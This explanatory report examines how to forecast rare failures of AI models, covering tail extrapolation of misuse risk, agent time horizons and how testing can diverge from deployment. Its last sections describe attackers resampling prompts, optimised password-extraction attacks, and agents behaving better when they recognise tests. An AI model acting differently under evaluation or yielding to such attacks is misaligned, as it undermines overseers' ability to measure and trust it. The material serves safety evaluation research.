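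Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 test prompts to forecast misuse in a simulated deployment of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over all the sizes they tried, the average error for the riskiest prompt was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. They report that 72 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by a factor of thousands. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, and it underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for their method.

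In most of these tests, "failure" meant producing one particular harmful sentence, because the probability of a fixed sentence can be calculated without sampling. Real failures can take many forms. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, 75 percent of the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest prompt would fail on more than half of its tries.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the ten highest scores are representative of the tail. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes. They had a language model generate all the prompts for a given substance from one instruction, which probably made the prompts more alike than those of real users. Their deployments were also at most 1,000 times as large as their tests.

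Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tried the method on toxic prompts that real users had written. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. All the models received prompts from the same collection, so the result is less decisive than eleven separate tests would be. But it is good evidence that forecasts can be too low on ordinary users' prompts as well as in specially designed tests.

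The forecast error has several sources. One is noise, because another test set would have a different ten highest scores. Another is curvature, because the true tail may rise faster or more slowly than the line. The forecast can also be too low if the test contains no examples of a rare and especially risky kind of prompt.

One of their experiments shows how easily this last problem arises. The model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 percent of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts had about an 87 percent chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 had about a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the milder prompts, and no formula can recover information about the attacks.

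Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that a line through its highest test scores also predicts its highest scores on a larger set. This reduced the prediction's squared error about 60-fold on new passwords, and a gentler version of the training reduced it 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. The training requires a large sample of prompts like those in deployment, so it does not solve the problem for kinds of prompt that nobody has thought of.

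Angell and colleagues report more success with extreme value theory. They used their own estimates of each prompt's failure probability and say the method accurately predicted both average and worst-case harm on new prompts. The two papers are compatible because the method's accuracy can depend on how well the test prompts represent deployment.

### Whether failures arrive at a constant rate during a task

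For an AI agent that works through a long task, developers also want to know how the chance of success depends on the task's length. The simplest assumption is that the agent has the same chance of ruining the task in every minute of it. If h is that failure rate and L is the length of the task, the chance of success is:

e^(−hL)

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that it completes with a given probability. If the agent fails at a constant rate h per unit of that time, its 50 percent horizon is ln 2/h and its 80 percent horizon is ln 1.25/h, so the 80 percent horizon is about 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon.

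METR's figures for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, do not fit the expected ratio of about 0.32 between the 80 percent and 50 percent horizons. The model's 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours, so its 80 percent horizon should have been at least 5 hours 9 minutes. METR's figure was 3 hours 6 minutes, which is at most 0.19 times the 50 percent horizon.

Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and this could account for the gap. If h varies between tasks according to a gamma distribution, the average chance of success is:

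(1 + βL)^(−α)

With α at 0.5, a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours gives an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours. The agent fails on the hardest tasks even when they are short, which lowers the 80 percent horizon, while the easier tasks keep its success rate up as tasks get longer.

Another explanation works almost as well. The agent may fail 10 percent of tasks whatever their length, perhaps because it misunderstands the instructions or the scoring is wrong, and have a constant failure rate on the rest. The 80 percent horizon would then be 3 hours 12 minutes. The two explanations lead to very different predictions about high reliability. With the gamma distribution, the agent would succeed 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 6 minutes, compared with about 14 minutes if it had a constant rate for all tasks. If it fails 10 percent of tasks whatever their length, it will never reach 99 percent, even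 on very short tasks.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The 16-hour figure is a lower limit, and a longer true horizon would make the ratio even smaller. METR reads both horizons from one curve fitted to results at all task lengths, so their ratio depends partly on the curve's shape. The figures are therefore a reason to doubt a constant failure rate, but they can't show which alternative is right.

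### When use differs from testing

All these predictions assume that inputs have the same probabilities in later use as in testing. Attackers deliberately break this assumption. A user who sends a request once may have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, but an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. Repeated sampling predicts how often this attack succeeds well if the attacker never changes the prompt.

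Most determined attackers will change the mix of inputs a system receives, and use what they learn from each attempt. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only against attackers who do not adapt. Forecasts like these, and growth curves fitted to ordinary use, can therefore predict far too low a failure rate. Successful attacks can also spread if someone posts a working prompt online, and an input that made up one request in a billion may soon make up one in 10,000.

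Ordinary users cause similar problems unintentionally when they word a request differently. Angell and colleagues found that harmless changes in wording could change a request's probability of getting a harmful answer by several powers of ten. An estimate based on 10,000 answers to one wording may therefore be accurate for that wording but wrong for another. Testers can reduce this problem by sampling many wordings, but only if they know roughly how people will phrase their requests.

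Schwarzer and Niekum measured how forecast error changes when the mixture of prompts differs between testing and deployment. In the password experiment, they took the test prompts from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds. The squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. Training the model on the same mismatch removed most of the error, but a developer can do that only with examples of the prompts that deployment will contain.

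Deployments also change when developers update the model, its instructions or the tools it can use. An update makes extrapolation from a growth curve less reliable, and the sampled probabilities then describe the earlier version. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues find no long-term public record that links failures to the amount of use and the version of the system. Existing lists of incidents leave out how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

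Tests can also mislead if the agent recognises them. Suppose an agent fails on 1 percent of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but on only 0.01 percent of the tests it recognises. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, its failure rate in testing is about 0.11 percent, roughly a ninth of the rate on real tasks. More tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error. The error would also affect a growth curve, a sampled failure probability and a forecast from the riskiest prompts, since all three use the agent's behaviour in tests.

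Tests can also overstate how often a model will fail in use. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, one research model stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real, so it could attack fictional targets in tests more often than it would attack real ones. To estimate the size of such errors, developers would have to give each model matched tasks that differ only in how real they appear, and compare the failure rates.
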